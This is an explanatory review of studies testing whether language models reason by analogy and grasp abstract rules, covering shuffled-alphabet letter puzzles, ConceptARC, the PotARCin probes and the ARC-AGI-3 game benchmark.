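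Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning that the ability arose from general training on text without anyone training the model for it. The scores support this conclusion only if the problems were new to the model. The researchers had just invented the digit matrices, but letter-string puzzles had been in print for decades.

### Shuffled and invented alphabets

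Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles on the web during training. They put the alphabet in a random order and showed it with each problem:

`xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse`

In this alphabet, replacing the last letter with its successor turns bfzt into bfzn, because n follows t. The same rule turns pdic into pdis. A solver who understands the rule can apply it by consulting the list, but one who has only learned which letters usually follow which will fail, because nobody writes the alphabet in this order. A large drop in the score therefore suggests that the solver depended on familiar sequences.

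Hodel and West also increased the spacing, so that letters moved by two places instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 solved less than 10 percent of the problems in four of the six categories, while 121 undergraduates continued to do well. GPT-3 did better only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where it could delete or rearrange the letters it was given.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and also invented alphabets of non-letter symbols. They gave 14 problems to each of 263 people recruited online, and also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

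Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75.4 percent of the problems without complications, GPT-3 48.8 percent, GPT-4 45.2 percent and GPT-3.5 35.0 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse on the altered ones and worst on symbols. This difference shrank on harder problems. With three complications, people solved only 26.0 percent and GPT-4 19.5 percent, and neither did much worse when the alphabet changed.

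The human scores are an important control because they show that the altered puzzles were not simply harder for everyone. But the argument also depends on the alteration adding no difficulty that affects models more than people. Lewis and Mitchell checked part of this by asking the models which letter came just before or after another in each new alphabet. When the letters had been reordered, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97 percent of the time. It made no mistakes when the alphabet was made of symbols.

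### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, proposed a different reason for the drop. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in a list to use a shuffled alphabet, and that language models were known to count badly. The low scores could then reflect a difficulty unrelated to analogical reasoning, just as presenting a puzzle as an image can hide a model's ability to reason about it.

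They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, qahv becomes qahm in the alphabet above, and the solver has to change kwbf in the same way. The model wrote code to look up the positions of the letters in qahv, which are 12, 13, 14 and 15, counting x as 0. In qahm, they are 12, 13, 14 and 17. The model inferred that the last letter moves two places, and moved f two places to get kwbt. Nobody had told it to use code or look at positions.

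GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 percent of the problems. When it could run code, it did about as well as the people who took the same test, in groups of 99 and 97. When the researchers told the code-equipped model not to run code, it scored 22.5 percent, so the improvement came from the code. Asking GPT-4 to reason in words first helped somewhat but left it well below people. In a separate test, GPT-4 had to say how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8 percent of the time.

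The recovery was uneven across problem types. In a preprint of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) list the errors from 120 problems. The model with code solved 64 of the 80 problems that did not involve fixing or sorting a sequence. Nine of its 16 errors on these problems came from one category, in which it guessed the spacing without running code to check it. The counting explanation would predict such errors. The model solved none of the 20 fixing problems and 6 of the 20 sorting problems.

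Many of these errors were defensible answers. For example, the change from xklyw to xylkw could mean "sort the letters" or "swap the second and fourth". The second rule turns hrqaj into haqrj, which the researchers counted as wrong. Of all the errors reported in the preprint, 46 percent followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the puzzles require numbered positions. A solver can see that n follows t without knowing that t is ninth in the list. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string world, so a model that solves the puzzles by subtracting positions is doing something the puzzles were not designed to test.

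The two groups' checks seem to conflict, since GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbor but not the distance between two letters. Solving an analogy requires noticing that n is one place after t, then finding the letter one place after c. Lewis and Mitchell tested the second step, and Webb and colleagues tested something closer to the first. It is debatable whether failure at the first step is irrelevant to analogy. Noticing how two letters are related is part of finding the rule, but Copycat had those relations built in, so its designers treated them as knowledge a solver brings to the puzzle.

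The success with code is also weaker evidence for the counting explanation than it first appears. Converting letters to positions removes the need to count, but it also makes an unfamiliar sequence familiar, since 12, 13, 14, 15 looks the same in any alphabet. A model that depended on familiar material would therefore also recover. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve new problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that the model did so on its own. This is a good argument for crediting GPT-4 and its code tool together with some ability to solve analogies, but it does not show why GPT-4 failed without the tool.

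### Tests that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about some further tests:

| Test | If models depend on familiar material | If models have trouble finding letters in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new alphabet, but only rules that delete or repeat letters | Scores fall | Scores hold |
| Alter a puzzle that involves no alphabet | Scores fall | Scores hold |
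| Select models that can find letters in the new alphabet | Scores still fall | Scores hold |
| State the rule and ask the model to apply it | Scores recover | Scores stay low |

Results on rules that only delete or repeat letters support the counting explanation. GPT-3 could still remove a repeated letter in Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, found that four later models had no trouble repeating letters in unfamiliar alphabets, although some of them struggled to find the previous letter or the one two places ahead. If strange-looking strings alone caused the failures, the models should have failed at repetition too.

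Lewis and Mitchell's work on digit matrices supports the opposite conclusion. They moved the empty cell from the bottom-right corner to a random position, a change that requires no counting through an alphabet. GPT-4's score fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5 to 77.1 percent. GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine trials of a simple matrix, so it had not misunderstood the format. A gap in the middle may be harder to fill than one at the end for a system trained to continue text, but that would be a different extra demand from counting. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on every familiar feature.

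Stevenson and colleagues came closest to checking whether models that can find letters still fail at analogies. They gave five short problems in each of three alphabets to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and the four models. The Greek alphabet was unfamiliar to the children, and the list of symbols was new to everyone. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
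|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The researchers then asked the models directly for the letter one or two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy scores fell. GPT-4o also did well in Latin and Greek, but its analogy score was 22 points lower in Greek than in Latin. Trouble finding letters can't easily explain those declines. Llama's results are consistent with that explanation, since it was poor at both tasks in the symbol alphabet. All four models also did worse on two-place steps than on one-place steps.

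The models also sometimes copied the change literally, answering gcc where the expected answer was gii, which adults and children never did. But the check on finding letters had only 20 questions per alphabet. The analogy problems combined several operations in one answer, so a model might find one letter reliably and still make mistakes when it has to find several at once. Stevenson and colleagues also limited the models' answers to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left almost no room to work through the steps.

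None of these studies told the model the rule for a whole string, such as "replace the last letter with the one two places later." Doing so would directly separate finding a rule from carrying it out. On the available evidence, trouble finding letters explains part, but not all, of the older models' decline on altered alphabets. The claim that GPT-3 had a very general ability to reason by analogy was too strong, but the drop in scores did not show that it had no such ability.

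### The shuffled alphabet in 2026

Newer models can reason at length before answering, which helps them count. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models answered 80.3 percent of letter-counting questions correctly without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of it. This suggests that the obstacle Webb and colleagues described has become much smaller, although counting letters is a different task from finding them in a list.

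Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the shuffled-alphabet test on five recent models. Each model attempted 600 problems with one-place steps and 600 with two-place steps. The table gives the percentages solved:

| | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
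| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5 percent that people averaged on the two-place problems in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. Long and colleagues do not report giving the models a code tool. Even at its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 percent of the one-place problems, about four times GPT-4's overall score without code. The best models can therefore handle an alphabet order on which earlier models did poorly.

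Such high scores don't show why GPT-4 failed. OpenAI changed the training and the amount of reasoning between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may be better at finding letters, at finding rules, or at both. GLM-5.3's score halved when the steps grew from one place to two in the same alphabet. This looks like trouble with counting, but it could also be because two-place sequences are less common in ordinary text.

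Performance also varied by type of problem. On two-place problems that required fixing a sequence, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 percent, GLM-5.3 7 percent and Kimi-K3 48 percent. These low scores may reflect a real weakness, but some of them may reflect a different reading of the puzzle, because Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer and did not classify the errors. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 with code also failed all the fixing problems, but 16 of its 20 answers followed a valid alternative rule.

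The altered test is also less novel now, because Hodel and West's alphabet and problems have been public since 2023 and newer models may have trained on them. In 2024 Webb and colleagues addressed the same concern by writing a second alphabet, on which GPT-4 with code did about equally well. Long and colleagues tested models on one shuffled alphabet but not on the ordinary one, so their results don't show how much the change of alphabet lowered the models' scores. Repeating the test with newly shuffled alphabets and the ordinary one would measure that drop, and questions about finding letters would help explain it.

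## ConceptARC and PotARCin: whether a solver has grasped the rule

Some wrong answers to the letter-string puzzles followed a valid rule that the researchers had not expected. Right answers can also come from unexpected rules, and a score does not show which rule a solver used. Testers can ask for the rule along with the answer, or make the solver use the same rule in several ways. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, including Melanie Mitchell, have done both with ARC-style grids.

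### Sixteen concepts, 480 puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 rarely shows whether a solver has grasped an idea such as counting, because its tasks are not variations on shared ideas. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built a simpler set of tasks that are. They chose 16 basic concepts, such as counting, inside versus outside, and above versus below, and wrote ten tasks by hand for each. Each task has three test grids, for a total of 480.

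In the sameness group, for example, the solver must keep only objects with the same shape in one task and only lines with the same direction in another. In a third, a gray line divides the grid into halves, and the solver copies both halves if they match but only the left one if they don't. A shortcut that solves one task is unlikely to solve most of its group.

Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people online and allowed three attempts per puzzle. Average success ranged from 83 percent for the hardest concept to 97 percent for the easiest. They had excluded another 67 recruits who failed very simple tasks or gave empty explanations, so these figures describe people who were making an effort. GPT-4 scored between 3 and 33 percent. The program that won the 2020 ARC contest scored between 23 and 77 percent, although it only searches through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations.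 A program can therefore do moderately well on a concept group without having anything like the concept.

### Answers and the rules behind them

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC to separate performance from competence. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A model received each puzzle either as text, with a digit for each color, or as images, and had to return an answer grid and a rule in words. In some runs it could also write and run Python programs. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the earlier human study, in which people saw images. These are the percentages of puzzles solved on the first attempt:

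| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

By accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better than people when the puzzles were given as digits and very poorly when they were given as pictures. The team then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses a different pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

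One text puzzle produced all three kinds of rule. In its examples, the top and bottom objects disappear and the objects between them stay. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost colored regions, which is the intended idea. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each color, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example, so the team classified it as unintended rather than incorrect, although it gave the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which is incorrect because it does not fit all the examples.

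An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colors and the answer is the color in the middle. With Python available, Claude got the right answer using a rule that doesn't refer to the middle. It found the color numbers that occurred least often and picked the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

The researchers classified rules from all three models only for the runs with Python. The next table divides up the correct answers, in percent, with the models working from text and the people from images:

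| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 percent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. The human figure is the least certain because many of the rules from people were missing or unclear. The human share would be 9 percent if these rules resembled the rest, and 26 percent, about the same as o3's, if all of them were unintended or incorrect. The higher figure is unlikely, but the data do not rule it out.

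### Why accuracy was too high on text and too low on images

The gap between accuracy and grasp of the rule is easier to see across all 480 puzzles, including those the model got wrong. According to figures from Beger and colleagues, o3 without Python gave the intended rule for 55 percent of the text puzzles and 30 percent of the image puzzles. Its accuracy was higher than that on text, at 77 percent, but lower on images, at 6 percent.

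On text, part of the explanation is that digits, unlike colors, can be compared by size and are odd or even. In an above-and-below puzzle, o3 identified the stray color as the one with the largest number, which happened to be true in both examples. A model can earn a point with a rule like this without any grasp of position. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

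When the puzzles were shown as images, the models often recognized the idea but misread the picture. They got the size of the grid wrong or placed an object one cell off, which is enough to fail a puzzle. Even when the models could use Python, the team found visual errors in 49 percent of o3's image answers, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's. Python helped o3 most, because o3 could use image-analysis software to measure the grid. If the puzzles are supposed to measure abstraction, most of this difficulty is irrelevant to that.

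Another experiment suggests that the trouble is mostly with vision. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had a model describe each picture in a puzzle separately, so that no description could hint at the rule connecting them. A model then tried to solve the puzzle with the descriptions added. Scores rose substantially on three sets of ARC-like puzzles. A weaker model that received a stronger model's descriptions did nearly as well as the stronger model working alone. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they traced about 80 percent of failures to perception.

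Perception and abstraction may not be separate abilities in these puzzles. Describing six cells as "an L-shaped object" already involves some abstraction, and Moskvichev and colleagues note that recognizing an object in an ARC grid can require attention to context. A stronger model's descriptions may therefore supply some of the abstraction as well as the perception.

Accuracy on text overstated how well o3 and Gemini grasped the rules, but not how well Claude did. With Python, o3 gave the intended rule in 57 percent of its answers and Gemini in 46 percent, well below their accuracies of 76 and 60 percent. Claude gave the intended rule for 57.5 percent of the puzzles and solved 55 percent. It often stated the right idea but then produced the wrong grid, or the right grid in the wrong format. o3 was 21 points more accurate than Claude, even though the two gave the intended rule about equally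 often.

### Whether a stated rule is the one the solver used

All this depends on the rules accurately describing how the solver found the answer. Beger and colleagues compared rules with the grids that came with them and found that they matched in 92 to 98 percent of the cases examined. The models were therefore not writing rules unrelated to their answers, but they could have found a grid some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The human data have a similar weakness, since people described their solution only after they had solved the puzzle.

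The rules also varied from run to run. The team gave each model the same 48 text puzzles three times. The totals hardly changed, but the rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56 percent of puzzles. The shares therefore describe a model's general tendency and are a poor guide to whether it grasps a particular puzzle.

### Who decides which rule was intended

ConceptARC's designers supplied the intended rules, and two of them also worked on the later study. One team member classified each rule and another reviewed the decision. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85 percent of the time, which gives a score of 0.70 after correcting for chance agreement. The classification is therefore fairly reliable, though other people might dispute the standard the annotators shared.

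One rule open to such a dispute comes from the inside-and-outside group. Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. The team considered this a stand-in for the idea of containment, but an area that reaches the edge without crossing a line is close to what a mathematician would call "outside". The rule does have a weakness, since it works cell by cell and would leave the middle of a thick magenta shape unchanged. A critic could still object that the annotators marked it down partly for its vocabulary.

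Another problem with the comparison with people is that they saw colors, so they could not use the order of the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, though nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the claim that high scores on this text format demonstrate humanlike abstraction. The reply is fair, but the study still compares two formats as well as two kinds of solver.

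The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the public evaluation tasks in their original form and with each digit replaced by a punctuation mark or other symbol. With the symbols, its average score over two runs fell from 79 to 65 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. That is plausible, though the new symbols may also be harder to read. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of that score did not come from numerical shortcuts.

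### Defect or difference

A model can find a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend but that still works. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver must find the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This makes some sense, because the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. The rule fits the examples and would give correct answers on all three of the task's test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly visible and a shape above it were thin.

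*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, proposes that people developed the concept of understanding to keep track of robust competence, so that they know whom to trust with a problem and whom to learn from. On this view, Claude's rule is defective because it breaks easily, whether or not a person would think of it. A solver whose unfamiliar rule held up under every variation would count as understanding the puzzle, though the solver might be hard to learn from. Beger and colleagues welcome unhumanlike patterns in some work, such as protein analysis, but want models that collaborate with people to share human concepts.

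The study's data suggest that unintended rules often fail beyond the examples. When the puzzles were given as text and the models could use Python, o3 got the right grid 96 percent of the time when it gave an intended rule and 55 percent when it gave an unintended one. The figures were 95 and 54 percent for Gemini, and 77 and 36 percent for Claude. Both kinds of rule fit the examples, so a tester who looked only at the examples could not have told them apart.

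This is somewhat circular, because the right grid is whatever the intended rule produces. A solver whose rule fits every example but gives a different grid has not contradicted anything in the puzzle. The usual defense is that ARC solvers are implicitly expected to prefer simple rules built from core knowledge. By that standard, sorting shapes by size and then by color number is a worse rule than removing the top and bottom ones. But simplicity depends partly on the format, and "the largest number" is a very simple rule for a solver that reads the grid as digits. The unintended rules are therefore good evidence that the models lack some humanlike habits of abstraction, but weaker evidence of a general defect in reasoning.

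### Potemkin understanding

Asking for a rule still relies on words, and people sometimes recite definitions they can't use. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap in language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, and one or two questions will expose it. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Formally, let f be a solver's way of sorting examples into valid and invalid, and f* the correct way. A set of questions is a keystone if any human f that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A solver has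 potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere. A test that is valid for people is therefore not valid for models that misunderstand things in ways people never do.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged about 28 percent of examples of it, and failed 40 percent of requests to produce an example and 40 percent of requests to edit one. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not follow it. (The published rate for misjudged examples is 55 percent, because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would count as 100.)

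*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions without being able to apply them. The objection is serious because the argument requires that a correct definition show a person understands the concept, and the researchers did not measure how often people fail this way. They offer examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make. The post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The result is therefore good evidence that these models have a gap between defining concepts and applying them, but it does not establish that people lack the same gap.

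The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether that example fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its earlier example in about 32 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 2 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. This inconsistency may be more common in models that do not reason before they answer.

### One rule, five probes

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, released in September, applied the idea to ARC-AGI-1. A grid puzzle suits it better than a haiku does, because a program can check every answer. For each of the 400 public training tasks, they used one program that generates new examples of the rule and another that applies the rule to any input. They then tested each rule with five probes, shown here with the puzzle in which a red object moves until it touches a blue one:

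| Probe | What the solver has to do | In the red-and-blue puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that carries out the rule | Write code that finds both objects and moves the red one up to the blue one |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five input and output pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair in which red stops one cell short |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw the objects apart in new positions, then draw them touching |
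| Editing | Repair a faulty pair without changing too much of it | Move red the last cell |
| Inversion | Find an input that would lead to a given output | Move red some distance back from blue |

The probes vary in strictness. A Definition program has to work on about 300 examples, and a model fails Classification if it gets even one of five judgments wrong. Editing allows up to 70 percent of the cells to be changed. Inversion requires only one valid input, and the researchers observed that models often gave the simplest possible one.

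They tested five models, mostly at low reasoning settings. Three are proprietary (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), and two come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax. The table gives the percentages of tasks passed, averaged over two runs:

| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzle | 84.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 72.9 |
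| Definition | 73.6 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 | 56.6 |
| Classification | 83.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 42.4 |
| Constrained generation | 77.2 | 88.0 | 78.9 | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| Editing | 84.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| Inversion | 85.1 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| All five probes | 46.6 | 58.2 | 37.6 | 38.6 | 20.6 |
| All five, if independent | 34.0 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 20.1 | 8.1 |

The proprietary models solved 84 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles, but the five models passed all five probes on only 21 to 58 percent of the tasks. The ranking of the models also changed. Kimi was the weakest on ordinary puzzles, 24 points behind Claude, but matched Claude on the share of tasks where it passed all five probes. Gemini and Claude were nearly equal on ordinary puzzles but 21 points apart on that stricter measure.

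### The arithmetic of passing everything

Much of the fall is to be expected when a solver must succeed five times instead of once. If a solver passes each probe 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will pass all five 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). At 80 percent per probe, it will pass all five 33 percent of the time. These drops can occur even if the solver has no special trouble connecting the different uses of a rule.

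Beger, Yi and Mitchell allow for this by multiplying each model's five scores, which gives the last row of the table. For GPT-5.4, 0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 is about 34 percent. Its actual result was higher, at 46.6 percent, and every other model also beat its product. This is because tasks differ in difficulty, so a model that passes one probe on an easy task will probably pass the others. If GPT-5.4's failures had all fallen on the same tasks, it would have passed everything on 73.6 percent of tasks, its lowest single score. Its actual result is closer to the 34 percent that independent failures would produce.

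This comparison cannot show whether different probes find anything that repeating one probe would miss, so the researchers ran a second test on 20 tasks for which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Using each of the five probes once exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent when a single probe was used five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappears without the Constrained generation probe (15.0 versus 14.4 percent). Most of the failures on these tasks were therefore ordinary unreliability, which repeating one probe would also have revealed.

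GPT-5.4's results were quite unreliable. When the researchers drew ten new sets of questions for each of 20 tasks, the model failed at least one set on 15 of the tasks. In the main experiment, it passed all five probes on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle the same rule correctly next time, which weakens even the claim that an ARC score measures a dependable skill at the task.

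Claude passed all five probes on 37.6 percent of tasks when it could reason before answering and on 21.8 percent when it could not. Most of the other models ran at low reasoning settings, so their scores probably understate what they could do with more time.

### Finding a rule again or failing to use it

Each probe began a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule from the examples every time, whereas a person who has just explained a rule still knows it at the next question. When a model writes a correct program and later accepts a faulty pair, it may be unable to use the rule, or it may have found a different rule the second time.

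Beger, Yi and Mitchell examined the cases in which a model had written a correct program, meaning one that worked on the puzzle's own examples and test. When the model answered another probe incorrectly, its answer matched the program's output only 21 percent of the time. They call this a potemkin-like failure, in which models contradict a rule they have stated correctly. But a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is close to inevitable. It shows only that the mistakes did not come from applying one wrong rule consistently.

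In the published counts, the five models got 7 percent of the individual Classification judgments wrong after writing a correct program, as well as 16 percent of the pairs they invented and 10 percent of the Inversion inputs. So a model that could state a rule as working code could usually use it in other ways, but the exceptions were common enough to matter. Showing each model its own program before the other probes would help distinguish forgetting the rule from failing to use it.

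In the classification task, wrong answers from people were generally harder to reject than wrong outputs from deliberately damaged rule programs. GPT-5.4 accepted 8 percent of the human errors and 2 percent of the program outputs. Human errors tend to come from a similar rule or a small mistake, so rejecting them requires a more exact understanding of the rule.

The examples determine how exact that idea can be. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, every grid is three cells wide and has one gray cell per row, whose position determines the color of the row. An earlier researcher's generator extended the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That version fits the examples, but a solver has little reason to expect it. Across the tasks, the models' programs were right only about 3 percent of the time on examples from this broader generator. The researchers avoided the problem by using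 a generator that stays close to the original examples, although some pairs they label invalid may still fit another reasonable rule.

### Newly made puzzles and missing people

Some developers have trained models on the public training tasks, so the researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, with rules involving concepts such as bouncing objects, paths and map coloring. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 17 percent for Kimi to 64 percent for Claude, but the models passed all five probes on only 1 to 8 percent of the tasks.

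These scores are too low to rank the models. Claude scored 8 percent and MiniMax 1 percent, but with two runs of 50 tasks their margins of error overlap. Some of the individual scores are also close to what a solver could get without looking at the pairs. A solver that called every pair invalid would pass Classification on 16 percent of the tasks, while Gemini scored 19 percent and MiniMax 14 percent.

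Familiarity may explain part of the drop, since GPT-5.4 solved 84 percent of the public puzzles in the ordinary way but only 31 percent of the new ones. The new puzzles may also be harder. The researchers estimate that the difficulty falls between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they did not measure it. P-ARC is now public too, along with programs that can generate unlimited practice material, so a high score from a future model would be harder to interpret.

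The largest gap in the evidence is that untrained people did not take the five probes on either set of puzzles. Team members showed each new puzzle to at least one colleague who had not written it, and kept it if at least one person found the answer. In the New York University study, online workers solved an average of 76 percent of the public training tasks within three attempts. If they did equally well on each probe and their failures were independent, they would pass all five on about 26 percent of tasks, which is below the scores of four of the five models. Their failures would probably cluster on hard tasks, as the models' did, so the true figure could be much higher. Most people also can't write Python, so a fair human version would need a different Definition probe.

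The five models are also older than GPT-6 and its rivals, which have since scored over 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A related result suggests that newer models are better at applying a rule they are given. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test of 1,244 questions that gave a familiar term a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8 percent of them, compared with 95.0 percent for a version of GPT-5.6. That test states the rule in the prompt, whereas a PotARCin solver has to infer it from a few examples. Running the five probes on newer models and on people would show whether the remaining failures are still common and whether people make them too.

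## ARC-AGI-3: scoring how efficiently a new game is learned

In a grid puzzle, the solver sees all the examples at once and cannot ask for more. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the examples with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by playing. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed when they first played the same game.

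### From puzzles to games

The foundation had come to believe that developers could prepare models for grid puzzles by training them on millions of imitations. It wanted a test that was harder to prepare for and that also covered abilities static puzzles leave out. *ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities. Exploration means acting to get information. Modeling, which is the ability grid puzzles mainly test, means turning observations into an account of the rules that predicts what happens next. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for when nobody has said what counts as winning. Planning and execution means finding actions that lead to the goal, and changing course when something unexpected happens.

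Games also let a tester count actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which followed a trial with three public games, argues that this count reflects how efficiently a player turns information into a working strategy. It traces the idea to Chollet's definition of intelligence. One player may explore briefly and then carry out a plan, while another tries things at random until something works. Both finish the game, but the second needs many more actions.

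The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo an action or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games rely on the same kinds of core knowledge priors as the grid puzzles, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers ban letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

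### One game played through

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the public game tu93 as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees colored shapes and isn't told which one to control or where to take it. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games, which gives us some evidence of how they work this out.

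One player decided before the 14th action that the green endpoint was the goal, and confirmed this by reaching it on the 23rd. Enemies make the maze harder. A player noticed that one enemy seemed to follow the player's own path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it stayed. Another suspected that players could eat enemies, and tested this by following the path to them and eliminating them. An AI system in the same study tracked a patrol more exactly, recording its route as five row coordinates and finding that a round trip took eight moves.

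The game tu93 has nine levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 9 of the 13 people who tried the game finished all nine, which makes it one of the easier games.

### Checks for novelty

The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solution programs combined. For example, if the separate programs had 400 and 600 lines, a single program that solved both games would have to be longer than 500 lines for the games to count as different enough.

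This is a lenient test. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so if the harder one needs at least 600 lines, so does any program that solves both. If the designers always had the shortest possible programs, the test would reject a pair only when the same program was the shortest solution to each game. Real programs are rarely the shortest possible, so the test may also reject some pairs of closely related games. But two games that each need 500 lines could share 400 of them and still pass.

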